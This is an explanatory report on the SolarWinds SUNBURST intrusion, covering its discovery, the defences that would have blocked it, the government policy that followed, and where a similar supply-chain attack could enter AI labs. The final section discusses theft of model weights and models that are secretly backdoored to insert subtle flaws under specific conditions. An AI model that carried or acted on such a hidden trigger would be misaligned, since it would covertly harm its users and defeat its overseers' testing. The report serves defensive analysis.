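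Security tools did detect some of the activity. Palo Alto Networks' software stopped the Cobalt Strike download because it checked how programs behaved, and the Justice Department noticed a connection its server should not have made. But investigators failed to identify the source in either case. They looked for the usual causes of a compromised server, such as an unpatched flaw or a stolen password. Mandia told the Senate committee that a vendor's signed update was "the last place you'd look".

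### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye examined the SolarWinds software only after it had exhausted its other leads. Its investigation began in November 2020, when its security system raised an alert because an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, so this one could easily have been dismissed, but a member of the security team called the employee, who said the phone wasn't his.

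Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes Mandia saying that somebody was "accessing our network just like we do", but with a second device. The intruders had a valid account and had added their own phone to it, so they could pass the second login check as the employee. He testified that the intrusion was discovered in late November. By then the intruders had been in the network for several months.

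FireEye assigned about 100 people to investigate, working almost around the clock. They found that the intruders had stolen the company's "red team" tools, which imitate real attackers to test customers' defences. None of the stolen tools relied on a zero-day flaw, but criminals could have used them too. FireEye therefore prepared more than 500 countermeasures and released them for anyone to use. On 8 December it announced that a highly skilled attacker, probably working for a state, had broken in. By February 2021 it had seen no sign that anyone had used the tools.

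On 8 December FireEye had still not established how the intruders had got in. Its investigators exhausted almost every other lead before examining the SolarWinds software, which ran on the server with the earliest evidence of the break-in. The update had 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were programs or parts of programs. Without SolarWinds' source code, the analysts had to use software to convert the finished files into a form people could read. SUNBURST was somewhere in the resulting million-plus lines of assembly code, which lists a processor's individual instructions.

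FireEye informed SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December. Tim Brown, SolarWinds' head of security, told NPR that the caller said, "we've decompiled your code. We found malicious code." A reporter who already knew the story had phoned Mandia, who thought he had about a day before it came out. On Sunday, five days after its first announcement, FireEye published the traces that would let other organisations search for the backdoor.

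### How much of this was luck?

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the committee, asked whether the country would "still be in the dark" if FireEye had not detected the intruders and chosen to come forward. Senator Marco Rubio thought the operation might otherwise still have been going on that day.

FireEye was partly lucky. The intruders triggered an alert, and the analyst who saw it followed up by phone. A busier analyst might have assumed that an employee had a new phone and closed the case. The intruders had already been inside for months, and they might have stayed for months more if they had found a quieter way to pass the second check.

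But the rest had little to do with chance. FireEye had set up its network so that it could investigate a break-in properly, and few other victims could have assigned 100 experienced investigators to one question or read a million lines of assembly code. The SVR also risked being caught by choosing to break into a company whose business is catching intruders, presumably because it highly valued FireEye's tools and knowledge.

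Somebody would probably have found the backdoor eventually, because earlier investigations had come close. Between late May and November 2020, the Justice Department, Volexity, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye each noticed that something was wrong. In the first three cases, investigators got as far as the Orion server but did not find the backdoor in the software update.

If the SVR had not also hacked FireEye, it could plausibly have gone on reading American officials' email well into 2021. Three capable teams had already traced suspicious activity to a SolarWinds server and got no further. Mandiant, which helped with the Justice Department's case in the summer, was part of FireEye, the company that found the backdoor in December. The main difference by then was that FireEye was itself a victim. It had its own stolen tools to worry about, full access to its own machines, and no client who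 might be content to disconnect the server and move on.

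## Which defences would have stopped it?

SUNBURST would have failed at any customer whose firewall kept the Orion server off the internet. SolarWinds could probably have caught the backdoor before release by building Orion twice, on separate servers, and comparing the results. Engineers knew about both methods before the intruders built SUNSPOT. But neither method would have stopped the whole campaign, because the SVR had other ways to reach its victims' email.

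### Was the operation too sophisticated to stop?

Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in February 2021 that at least 1,000 "very skilled, capable engineers" had worked on the operation. Microsoft had asked its threat hunters, the staff who search networks for intruders, how many people it would take, given how much engineering went into each second-stage attack and how many attacks there seemed to be. Smith said the company had also asked others whether the estimate seemed wrong, and nobody had said it did.

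The figure of 1,000 engineers is an educated guess. Divided among nine agencies and about 100 companies, it comes to roughly nine engineers per victim, which seems like a lot for intruders who visited FireEye's systems only occasionally. But much of the work, such as preparing separate malware for each victim, would have happened out of sight.

The argument that the attack was sophisticated doesn't depend on the number. Kevin Mandia of FireEye argued at the same hearing that the country shouldn't expect every small or medium-sized company to defend itself against the SVR. He compared defenders to goalkeepers facing the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who will score sooner or later. If he is right, better precautions only postpone the next break-in, and the government has to impose consequences on whoever orders such operations.

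Senator Wyden objected to the impression that the American government and the biggest technology companies could have done nothing to protect themselves. He said the malware was "basically harmless" until it contacted its operators, and that a properly configured firewall would have prevented that contact.

The disagreement mattered for policy. Several senators pointed out that the intruders had worked from servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency may not monitor networks. If no other defence could have stopped them, there was a case for wider surveillance. Wyden opposed wider surveillance and wanted agencies to take well-known precautions first. The companies also had an interest in the answer, since Mandia said openly that when the government blames a foreign state for a breach, it weakens lawsuits against the breached companies.

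Late in the hearing, Smith largely conceded Wyden's point. He listed five practices: moving sign-on systems to the cloud, securing all devices, requiring a second login factor, limiting each account's privileges and running modern anti-malware software. An organisation that did all five, he said, "in all likelihood suffered almost no damage" even if the intruders got in. Smith named no victim that had tested this claim, and he recommended Microsoft products for two of the five, including Windows Defender, which Mandia had listed among the products that SUNBURST shut off. If five familiar precautions would have made the operation nearly harmless, it is hard to also call it unprecedented, unless sophisticated intruders can still rely on their victims' carelessness.

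### Blocking the server's outgoing connections

Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine may contact. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both recommended the strictest version, which blocks every connection except those the machine needs for its work. This would have stopped SUNBURST from contacting its operators for orders.

SUNBURST began with DNS lookups, which an organisation's own DNS server may pass on even for a machine that can't reach the internet. The operators could then have learned which network they had reached, but the firewall would have blocked the web connection that SUNBURST needed to do almost anything else.

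The backdoor needed internet access, but Ramakrishna testified that Orion did not. Wyden later raised this with CISA, and its acting director, Brandon Wales, agreed in June 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware" (CISA, 2021). CISA had seen such firewalls block the malware's connection attempts on victim networks, where the intruders then did nothing further.

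CISA did not name those networks. The best-known example is the IRS, which had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, as Wyden told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. As far as the IRS could tell, it was not compromised, although other parts of the Treasury were.

These outcomes are weaker evidence that the firewalls helped than they look, because the intruders passed over nearly all the exposed customers. These few networks would probably have escaped further attack even if their firewalls had not blocked SUNBURST. The way SUNBURST worked is better evidence, because it needed instructions to do serious harm and could not get them on these networks.

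Blocking has an advantage over detection because the defender doesn't need to recognise the attack. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked SUNBURST's control servers. CISA wrote that it knew of no agency or company whose tools for spotting unusual network behaviour would have detected or prevented the intrusion.

Many customers lacked this precaution partly because someone has to work out which connections each server needs and keep the list current as software changes. Security practitioners quoted by SC Magazine complained that this creates a sprawl of separate firewall rules. Mandia called the idea sound in theory but "operationally cumbersome", and said his company staged more than 600 simulated attacks a year without a firewall ever stopping one. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike called firewalls a "speed bump".

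Mandia's experience is a good reason not to rely on firewalls in general, but it is less relevant to this case. An office worker's laptop has to reach thousands of websites, which gives an intruder plenty of permitted traffic to hide in. A monitoring server has a narrow job and needs to reach few outside addresses, perhaps none. Writing firewall rules for one such server is much easier than for a whole network, and the intruders depended on this server.

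CISA agreed with the NSA and NIST advice but thought it impractical to order every agency to configure its firewalls the same way, because their needs differ. It also warned that blocking might not be feasible for some agencies and would not work against every kind of intrusion. In CyberScoop's *CISA doesn't know how many US federal agencies use firewalls*, Wyden called firewalls "a 1990s technology" and said the government should require basic precautions instead of weakening privacy laws. An order covering only monitoring servers, with exceptions for agencies that could justify them, would have met most of CISA's objection.

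An intruder who expected a firewall could look for an address it allowed. For example, some customers let Orion contact solarwinds.com, and the SVR, which was already inside SolarWinds' network, might have tried to relay its commands through that website. This would have been riskier than using the SVR's own domain, because SolarWinds' staff could have noticed the extra traffic.

### Comparing two copies of the same program

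Egress control has to be set up by each customer. A check at SolarWinds could have protected all of them at once.

SolarWinds could have built every Orion release on two servers from the same stored source code and compared the hashes of the resulting programs. If SUNSPOT had been on only one server, it would have swapped a file during that server's build, and only that server's program would have contained SUNBURST. SolarWinds would have found that the hashes didn't match and investigated before signing anything.

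The test compares finished programs, so SUNSPOT could not have evaded it by restoring the original source file. To pass, the infected server would have had to produce a file identical to the clean server's, which had no backdoor. The comparison might also have exposed the intruders' trial run in October 2019.

Two builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. In its written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Microsoft gave the example of a tool that inserts the current time into the program. Two builds made a minute apart then produce different files. Compilers can introduce other differences, as can outside components that change between builds. If engineers didn't remove these differences, comparing the builds would raise an alarm at every release, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

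*Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy. Microsoft had already worked on this for Windows 10, where it replaced the time stamp in some components with a value calculated from the component itself. Some of its compilers had offered an option for consistent output for several years, but its compiler for the widely used language C had not.

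The security argument was also public by January 2019, the month of the intruders' earliest known trace at SolarWinds. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *in-toto at the Reproducible Builds Summit* (2019), published that month, described build systems as attractive targets and explained that a mismatched result could reveal a compromise.

Few companies had acted on the idea. Even after the attack, much of the software industry thought reproducible builds were out of reach for most projects, according to *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023). The experience of Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, suggests that this was too pessimistic. Cascadian reports that about 96% of Debian's roughly 37,000 source packages are now reproducible. That took many years of work, though, and a company with old code and outside components might find the last few per cent very expensive.

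Debian's source code is also public, so outsiders can rebuild a program and compare it with the distributed version, which Orion's customers could not do. *From Pipelines to Provenance* (Agrawal and Bhardwaj, 2026), by two Red Hat engineers, sums up the appeal as "No trust required". When a commercial product's source code is secret, customers still have to trust the vendor to run the comparison and act on a mismatch.

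The two builds must also be independent. If SolarWinds had made its second build server by copying the first, it might have copied SUNSPOT too, and the two infected programs would have matched. An intruder could also attack the machine that compares the builds. If someone puts malicious code in the stored source, every server will include it in the program it builds. Microsoft made a similar point about ordinary flaws, which a reproducible build repeats without revealing.

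An intruder who expected this test would therefore probably tamper with the source code. Tampering there is harder to hide, because the repository records each change and other programmers may read it. A small, deliberate mistake that looked like an ordinary bug might still go unnoticed.

### How SolarWinds rebuilt its process

SolarWinds adopted a limited version of the test within six weeks of the disclosure. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes a check, introduced on 25 January 2021, that traced the finished program back to its source files and compared their hashes with those in the company's repository. The hash of the file SUNSPOT altered would not have matched. Since SolarWinds added this check so quickly, some protection of this kind would probably have been feasible earlier, even if a fully reproducible product was not.

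By July 2021 SolarWinds had recreated its build environment in Amazon's cloud, with further controls. It presented the finished system in June 2022. According to SolarWinds' article on the system, the company builds its software in one environment and again in a second, which has no internet connection and is open to only a few staff. A third environment scans the product for problems before release. The system also signs a record of every step and stores it in a database designed to prevent later changes.

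The build system now creates a machine for each task and destroys it afterwards. This would have hindered SUNSPOT, which relied on staying on one build server for months. An intruder would have to infect the template used to create the machines, or break in again every time.

Ramakrishna told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that different people would have access to the parallel systems, so that an intruder would struggle to compromise all of them at once. This separation matters as much as the number of systems. If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of compromising each of three systems, and success with one doesn't help with the others, the chance of getting all three is one in 1,000. If a single administrator's password opens all three, it is still one in ten. (The one-in-ten figure is invented.)

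SolarWinds (2022) called its parallel builds "first-of-its-kind", which exaggerates their novelty, since others had been promoting comparisons between builds for years. These descriptions come from the company, which had customers to win back. But the design does address how the SVR got in, and SolarWinds said it would release parts of it for other companies to use.

### Giving the monitoring software less power

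Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access their work requires. This would have made it harder for the intruders to get from the Orion server to the systems that control logins.

Many of Orion's tasks only require reading a machine's status. If a customer had given Orion accounts that could read but not change anything, an intruder who stole them could have mapped the network but not controlled it. The customer could also have kept the sign-on server in a separate part of the network that Orion could not reach. CISA had long recommended this practice, called segmentation, but told Wyden it had no data on how many agencies followed it.

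Limiting Orion's access would be less convenient for administrators, who use it to change settings as well as to watch for faults. They would have to give up some functions or do that work from another system. Old permissions also tend to accumulate, because people rarely report having too much access.

Least privilege would more likely have slowed these intruders than stopped them. They could have waited for an administrator to log in to the Orion server, or looked for a password elsewhere, and a single exposed administrator's password could have let them bypass many of the limits on Orion's own permissions.

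### Keeping signing keys in hardware

In its answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Microsoft said that customers could keep intruders from copying the key that signs their sign-in tokens by storing it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. Microsoft noted that the NSA gave the same advice.

A hardware security module, which signs tokens without releasing the key, would have stopped the intruders from copying the key and making tokens on their own machines. Treasury is probably the victim most likely to have benefited. But intruders who control the sign-on server could still use the module to sign false tokens, because it can't distinguish improper requests from proper ones. They would have to keep returning to the server, which would give defenders more chances to detect them, and they could no longer make tokens once they were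 shut out.

Storing token-signing keys in hardware security modules would have had a modest overall effect, because the intruders usually got in without forged tokens. A module would not have helped SolarWinds either, because the company would still have signed the backdoored update with its better-protected key.

### Waiting before installing updates

Some organisations delay installing an update so that others can try it first. This can catch a faulty release within days, but a customer would have had to wait about 264 days to avoid SUNBURST, because nobody exposed the backdoor until then. A customer who waited 90 days would have installed the first bad update in late June 2020, nearly six months before the exposure.

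Meanwhile, the customer would have gone without fixes for known flaws, which far more attackers can exploit. Senator Rubio complained to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the operation had "hijacked" the standard advice to install updates promptly. Smith compared software updates to a public health service because everyone relies on them.

Delaying updates also works only if other customers install them first. FireEye discovered SUNBURST because it had installed the update and the intruders then attacked it. If every customer had waited nine months, the discovery would probably have come later as well. Customers who happened to skip the three bad versions escaped, but skipping updates as a policy would leave them exposed to ordinary criminals.

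### Keeping logs for longer

Longer log retention would not have stopped the intruders, but investigators could have seen more of what they did. By default, Microsoft kept basic Office 365 logs for 90 days, according to its answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Customers could copy the logs elsewhere or pay for an advanced service that kept them for a year.

Intruders had access to the Justice Department's systems from about 7 May 2020, and the department noticed them on 24 December, 231 days later. Ninety days of logs would have gone back only to late September, missing about 60% of that period, while a year's logs would have covered all of it. After the attack, Microsoft announced that it would give government customers its advanced logging free for a year, which suggests that price was one reason agencies had lacked it.

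Keeping logs for a year would not have shown how the intruders got into SolarWinds. When the intrusion was disclosed in December 2020, those logs would have gone back only to December 2019, eleven months after the intruders' earliest known trace.

CISA missed the intruders' traffic while the operation was running, but after investigators published SUNBURST's traces, it used old network records to find agencies that might be affected. The intruders deleted logs, so an organisation needs to send copies quickly to a system that its ordinary administrators can't alter.

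### What if the intruders had expected these defences?

The SVR designed its operation for the networks as they were at the time. The table shows how each defence would have affected that operation, and what an intruder who planned for that defence could still have done.

| Defence | Step it would have broken | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control | SUNBURST's contact with its operators | Keeping a list of permitted connections | Orders sent through a permitted address |
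| Comparing separate builds | SUNSPOT's file swap | Making builds consistent; running separate systems | Malicious source code, or every system compromised |
| Least privilege | The move from Orion to the sign-on server | Lost convenience; more accounts to manage | Administrator passwords found elsewhere |
| Signing keys in hardware | Copying the key for sign-in tokens | Special equipment | False tokens requested from the device itself |
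| Delayed updates | Installation, but only after about nine months' delay | Known flaws left open | A backdoor that stays hidden longer |
| Longer log retention | None; it helps investigators afterwards | Storage and licence fees | Logs deleted or never collected |

Egress control and separate builds could each have blocked the attackers' route through Orion. The other defences would have limited the damage, or at least measured it.

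Comparing builds and controlling egress work better together against intruders who expect them. Comparing builds would lead the intruders to change the source code instead, where other programmers might see the changes. Egress control would then force them to find a permitted route out of every network they wanted to enter, and the routes would differ between customers. They might still succeed, but they would need more time and take more risks, and they could no longer rely on one file and one control domain to get into thousands of networks.

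Egress control would do much less against an intruder who wanted to destroy things than against a spy, who has to get documents out of the network. Destructive malware can carry its instructions with it and may not need a reply from the attacker. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, another part of the Russian government used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Smith told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the attack damaged 10% of Ukraine's computers.

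No precaution on the Orion server would have protected the victims whom the SVR reached by guessing passwords. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, expected the group to find another way in whenever defenders closed one, and its record supports that expectation.

Wyden was right about the Orion intrusions. SUNBURST could not work on a server without internet access, and most customers had no need to provide it. Smith and Mandia had a stronger case about the wider campaign, where the SVR could choose among many methods. Senator Warner told the committee that good precautions still make sense even if an intruder may get past them, because they make his work harder and improve the chances of detecting him.

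## Is commercial software harder to subvert now?

SolarWinds' own products are probably harder to subvert than they were in 2020, since the company now builds them on separate systems. For commercial software in general, buyers have little evidence either way. After the intrusion, the US government made its suppliers declare that they followed secure development practices. It planned to check those declarations but dropped the plan in June 2025. In January 2026 it let each agency decide whether to ask for them.

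### Getting the intruders out

On the day of the disclosure, CISA issued an emergency directive, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* (2020), that required civilian agencies to disconnect or power down every machine running an affected version of Orion. According to GAO, agencies that could copy a machine's memory and disks had to take it off the network but leave it running, and other agencies had to switch theirs off. Shutting a machine down would have erased any evidence in its memory.

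An agency's next steps depended on how far the intruders had gone. If they had done nothing beyond the backdoor's first contact, the agency could keep using Orion, provided it accepted the risk and rebuilt or upgraded the software. In January 2021, CISA (2021) named a minimum version, which the NSA had examined and found free of the malicious code already identified. The examination did not rule out another, undiscovered backdoor.

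Agencies where the intruders had gone further had a much harder job. CISA issued its full instructions for them in April 2021, four months after the disclosure. In May CISA (2021) published detailed guidance on evicting the intruders from an organisation's own machines and from its cloud services. An agency had to find the intruders and work out which systems they had reached before it isolated the affected networks, removed the intruders and rebuilt the machines. This order matters because intruders who lose one way in can use another that the defenders have missed, as happened at the think tank that Volexity investigated.

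By August 2021, four agencies had finished the first stage and had either carried out the eviction or planned to, deviating from the guidance in ways GAO does not describe. Another four had finished the first stage and did not have to go further. CISA was still reviewing their reports. GAO said this work provided "a degree of confidence" that the intruders had gone, but warned that they might still have undiscovered access.

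Poor records make it hard to be more confident than that. Twelve agencies told GAO what they had learned from the SolarWinds case and a later one, and eight said gaps in their logs and network coverage had kept them from responding quickly. Some agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none. An agency without logs can rebuild machines, but it has to guess which ones were compromised.

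Secrecy also slowed the work. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told GAO that law enforcement, companies and intelligence agencies had trouble sharing information because they handled it at different classification levels. Officials wanted a shared channel other than email, which the intruders had been reading.

### What the government asked of its suppliers

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, partly in response to the SolarWinds intrusion. The order (Federal Register, 2021) gives priority to "critical software", which includes programs with high privileges or direct access to networks, a description that closely fits Orion.

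The order required NIST, the government's standards agency, to issue guidance for software suppliers. Suppliers were to build their software on separately administered systems, audit the trust relationships between systems, require a second login factor and watch for attacks. They were also to protect their source code from tampering and keep evidence that they had done all this.

Some of these practices would have hindered the SVR at SolarWinds. A separately administered build server would have been hard to reach with an ordinary administrator's password. But the order does not list comparing two independent builds, the check most likely to have exposed SUNSPOT. Protecting the stored source code would not have helped, because the intruders did not alter it.

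The order also promoted the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which it compares to the ingredients list on a food packet. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, customers can use the list to see quickly which products contain it. It would have done little against SUNBURST, because the intruders hid the backdoor in one of SolarWinds' own files. An accurate list would have included that file without showing that anything was wrong with it.

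The order also required agencies to keep better logs and run software on their machines that detects suspicious behaviour. It called for guidance on limiting the privileges of critical software and keeping it in separate parts of the network. In August 2021 OMB defined four levels of logging, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies deadlines for reaching the top one. These measures dealt with weaknesses that had mattered in 2020. They would give customers a better chance of noticing a bad update, though they would not stop a vendor from shipping one.

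OMB then made the guidance for suppliers a requirement. Before using certain software, an agency had to obtain a signed declaration, or attestation, that the producer followed secure development practices. CISA wrote a common form for this. *Software De-Simplified*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, presents the form as a response to SolarWinds and some smaller attacks.

The producer vouched for itself on the form, and an honest company could have signed it while an intruder had access to its build server. SolarWinds could not have declared an implant it didn't know about. At best, the form would have pushed companies towards practices that make such an implant harder to install.

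### Why the government dropped the checks

Biden tried to strengthen the system four days before he left office. Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), said that some suppliers promised to follow good practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. Under the order, suppliers would send their declarations to CISA with supporting evidence. CISA would check that every declaration was complete and test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer declarations that failed to the Attorney General.

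Testing even a small sample of declarations might have made suppliers more careful. If CISA had tested a hypothetical one in 20 each year, a supplier that made a false declaration every year would have had about a 23% chance of selection within five years (1 − 0.95^5). A test of documents might still have missed the problem, but without any checks the only risk to the supplier is accidental discovery.

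President Trump removed these provisions less than five months later, in Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). He kept NIST's work on standards and set new deadlines for it. NIST was to update its secure-development framework, advise agencies on installing updates "securely and reliably", and work with industry to show how to apply the framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), the order more broadly shifted federal responsibilities for cybersecurity to industry or removed them.

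The declarations remained mandatory until 23 January 2026, when OMB made them optional. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both the memorandum that had required them and a companion policy. He called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real security investment and ignored the danger of insecure hardware. Agencies may still use CISA's form and may require suppliers by contract to provide a list of components on request. They must also keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security rules that match their own risks.

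The inventory may be the most useful of these, because an agency can't disconnect a product it doesn't know it has. The FAA, for example, had trouble counting its SolarWinds servers.

Vought had a point about the form, because nobody had shown that it made software safer, and a company can get better at filling in forms without improving its security. But his two-page memorandum contains no evidence that the form had failed, and the new approach is just as unproven. It also depends on each agency knowing what to ask for. A small agency has less expertise than CISA and less bargaining power than the whole government, and a large supplier may refuse its requests. The planned checks would have addressed the form's main weakness, but the government abandoned them before anyone could see whether they worked.

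Neither Trump's order nor Vought's memorandum revoked Executive Order 14028, and NIST's standards remain available to any company. CISA also continues to publish advice, including recommendations to agencies in July 2026 on assessing and patching open source software (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). A company that has improved its build process since 2020 has no reason to undo that work because a form has become optional, but federal buyers can no longer assume that a supplier has even claimed to have made such improvements.

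### Who examined what went wrong?

Executive Order 14028 also called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and private companies, to study major incidents. Biden made the events behind SolarWinds its first assignment and gave it 90 days from its establishment to make recommendations, but he set no deadline for establishing it. GAO found that the board did not exist in December 2021, a year after the disclosure, although the Department of Homeland Security was choosing its members.

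The National Security Council had meanwhile completed its own review and concluded that the government should spend more on detecting and responding to attacks, and should share information better with companies and among its own agencies. The full review is for official use only, so software companies could not read it to learn from SolarWinds' mistakes, and GAO had to rely on interviews with people who had contributed to it.

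In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences. The amended complaint of February 2024, quoted in NYU Law's *SolarWinds Corporation*, alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies". According to the legal commentary *SEC Enforcement* (2025), the case was unusual because the SEC rarely charges a company's security chief, and because it argued that weak cybersecurity amounted to a failure of internal accounting controls, the safeguards that companies must maintain over their books and assets.

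In July 2024 the judge, Paul Engelmayer, threw out most of the case. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) says he let only a narrow set of fraud claims proceed, over certain statements about cybersecurity. A year later the two sides told him they had agreed in principle to settle. On 20 November 2025 they jointly asked him to dismiss the remaining claims, and he approved the request. The dismissal is "with prejudice", so the SEC can't bring the same claims again.

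The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the dismissal only to "the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did not explain what had changed since the summer. SolarWinds and Brown gave up any related claims against the SEC and its staff.

The dismissal leaves the accusations against SolarWinds unresolved. No trial will test the SEC's account of how the intruders used the company's VPN, or decide whether SolarWinds misdescribed its own security. The second question matters beyond this case because the government's attestation system relied on suppliers to describe their own security accurately. Now that the SEC's case is over and CISA's planned checks are gone, a supplier that exaggerates its security has less to fear from either agency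 than it did at the start of 2025.

### Did the next big break-in come to light faster?

GAO's report covers a second major incident, which became public less than three months after SolarWinds. In early March 2021 Microsoft revealed that intruders were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, email software that organisations run on their own machines. Microsoft counted about 400,000 customers at risk worldwide. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

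The intruders began using the Exchange flaws in January 2021 at the earliest, about two months before the disclosure. SUNBURST was not exposed until nearly nine months after SolarWinds signed it. The agencies also responded more completely to the Exchange intrusion. All 23 civilian agencies in GAO's survey searched their Exchange servers for signs of intruders and repaired or disconnected the servers. Only 18 of the 23 had reported a forensic analysis for SolarWinds, though some of the others may never have run an affected version. None of the 24 major agencies declared a major incident over Exchange.

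The new rules can't explain the difference, because Biden did not sign his order until May. Experience may have helped a little. About ten companies joined the government's response to Exchange as formal partners, which they had not done for SolarWinds, and officials said this helped them see the full extent of the problem. But the companies joined after Microsoft's disclosure, so their help could not have made it happen sooner.

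The method of attack probably mattered more. The Exchange intruders broke into servers from outside and left web shells on them, small scripts that let them return even after the owner had repaired the flaw. A web shell is a file that doesn't belong on the server, so a defender who looks for one has a fair chance of finding it. SUNBURST was part of software the owner had chosen to install, in a file that carried the vendor's valid signature. States were behind both operations, so this difference in method doesn't reflect a divide between spies and ordinary criminals.

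The Exchange hack is therefore weak evidence that anyone would catch another compromised update sooner. Nobody had subverted Microsoft's product before it shipped, and a single case from early 2021 is not evidence about the years since. Supply-chain attacks on software that AI companies use, covered in the next section, are a closer comparison.

One part of the 2025 orders does address the failure in 2020 to connect the clues. Biden told CISA to develop a way to collect data from the detection software on agencies' machines, partly so that it could spot a campaign against several agencies. Trump kept this provision with small changes. If it works as intended, CISA could notice that monitoring servers at two departments were contacting the same unfamiliar domain, even if neither department thought its own case was important.

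Sharing data with CISA would have had limits in 2020. Of the three organisations that traced suspicious activity to an Orion server before FireEye did, only the Justice Department was a federal agency, so CISA would not have seen the other two's data. Shared data should help most against attackers who reuse their tools and servers. Against a group as careful as the SVR, CISA's best chance would be to detect the backdoor contacting the intruders' servers before they switched to separate servers for each victim.

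## Where could a similar operation enter an AI lab?

AI labs buy much of the same software as other large companies, and they have little more evidence than federal agencies do that a vendor's update is clean. Products that control logins, build code or manage machines are in a position like Orion's. In 2025 and 2026, suppliers and software packages repeatedly exposed OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. None of the accounts below reports the theft of model weights.

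### What would a state want from a lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it, and without the lab's monitoring or usage restrictions.

Training methods may be nearly as valuable as model weights, and they are easier to take. A rival that knew which methods had worked, and which expensive experiments had failed, could save a lot of time and money. The weights of a frontier model fill very large files, so a lab has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out, but a method may fit in an email. Researchers discuss their methods in messages, meetings and shared documents, much the same kind of material that the SVR took from federal agencies. An intruder who reached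 only a lab's office systems could therefore still steal its methods.

A state might also want to change a lab's models or code without anyone noticing. The SVR mostly read its victims' data, but its access to their networks would have let it alter that data too. Dave Banerjee, writing for IAPS, an AI policy institute, argues that labs have to protect the integrity of their systems as well as secure their weights against theft. He defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a model's outputs or behaviour.

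If an intruder altered a model that writes software so that it added a subtle flaw whenever it worked on one government's code, the lab itself would deliver the flaw to that government, as SolarWinds delivered SUNBURST to its customers. Limits on outgoing data would help less against this than against theft, as is also true of destructive malware.

Such a change could be very hard to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes models that appear normal in most cases but behave differently under specific conditions. A tester can check fairly easily for a known bad behaviour, but may never trigger it without knowing the condition. *Model Manipulation*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, includes tampered build processes among the ways to alter a model. It rates the difficulty of such attacks as "moderate", partly because many models come from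 open repositories with weak records of the models' origin. A lab's own guarded model may be harder to attack than that rating suggests.

Some of the defences that would have worked at SolarWinds don't carry over well to models. FireEye found SUNBURST by converting Orion into instructions that a person could read, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way. A lab can hash the finished weights to detect later changes, but the hash wouldn't detect earlier tampering with the training data. Building the product twice and comparing the results is also impractical, because training a frontier model again would be enormously expensive and small differences in the order of calculations would usually produce different weights anyway. A lab can still compare builds of its ordinary software, including the programs that run the training.

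Tampering is probably harder than theft, though, because the intruder has to understand the training process well enough to make a change that survives it and passes the lab's tests. The SVR has shown that kind of patience before, when it spent more than a year learning how SolarWinds built Orion.

### Which products have Orion's reach?

Labs publish little about the software they use internally, so most of this section is based on what each kind of product does in any large company.

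An attacker who controlled a lab's staff sign-on service could open researchers' mail and the code repository, and perhaps the cloud accounts where models run. Other sign-on products handle customers' logins. Daring Fireball's *WorkOS* (2025), a sponsor's message on a technology blog, names OpenAI as a user of WorkOS, which sells such a product. Control of that product would mainly endanger customers' accounts.

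Endpoint security agents are programs that watch individual computers for malware. They run with very high privileges on most of a company's laptops and servers, and many let security staff run commands remotely. An intruder who subverted one would have access as broad as Orion's, and would also control the tool meant to detect the intrusion.

Monitoring tools would expose a lab much as Orion exposed federal agencies, especially if they can change settings as well as read them.

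An intruder in a lab's code hosting or build services could read the training code, which contains many of the lab's methods, or swap files during a build, as SUNSPOT did. These services often also hold the keys for publishing and signing software.

Open-source packages are code that anyone can download and reuse. A package has the same access as the program that uses it, which may include passwords on a programmer's laptop or the weights on a server that runs a model. A package may be maintained by a single volunteer, whose account is much easier to take over than SolarWinds' build server was.

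Labs also rent computing power from cloud companies, whose control systems create, copy and delete the rented machines and their storage. An intruder with administrator rights to those systems might copy a disk that held model weights without logging in to the machine that used it.

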